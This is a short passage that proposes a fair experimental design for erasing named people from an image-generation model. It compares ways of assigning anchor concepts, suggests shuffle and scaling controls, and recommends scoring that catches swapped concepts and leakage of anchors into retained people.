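A fair test would keep the erasure list, the retain set, the editing method and the prompts the same, and tune the method's settings equally carefully for each assignment of anchors. It would compare four assignments:

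- one generic anchor for everyone
- one named person for everyone
- one anchor for each group of similar people
- a separate anchor for each person, checked for conflicts

Researchers could also shuffle the separate anchors among the erased people. If the shuffled anchors worked just as well, matching each person with a suitable anchor would be unnecessary. Repeating the test with 10, 50 and 100 names would show whether separate anchors become more or less useful as the list grows.

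The scoring would also have to change. The usual test checks whether "cat" still produces cats and "dog" still produces dogs, so a model that swapped the two would get a perfect score. Researchers should check every image for every concept on the erasure list. They should also check whether retained people now look like the anchors, especially any anchor assigned to many erased people.
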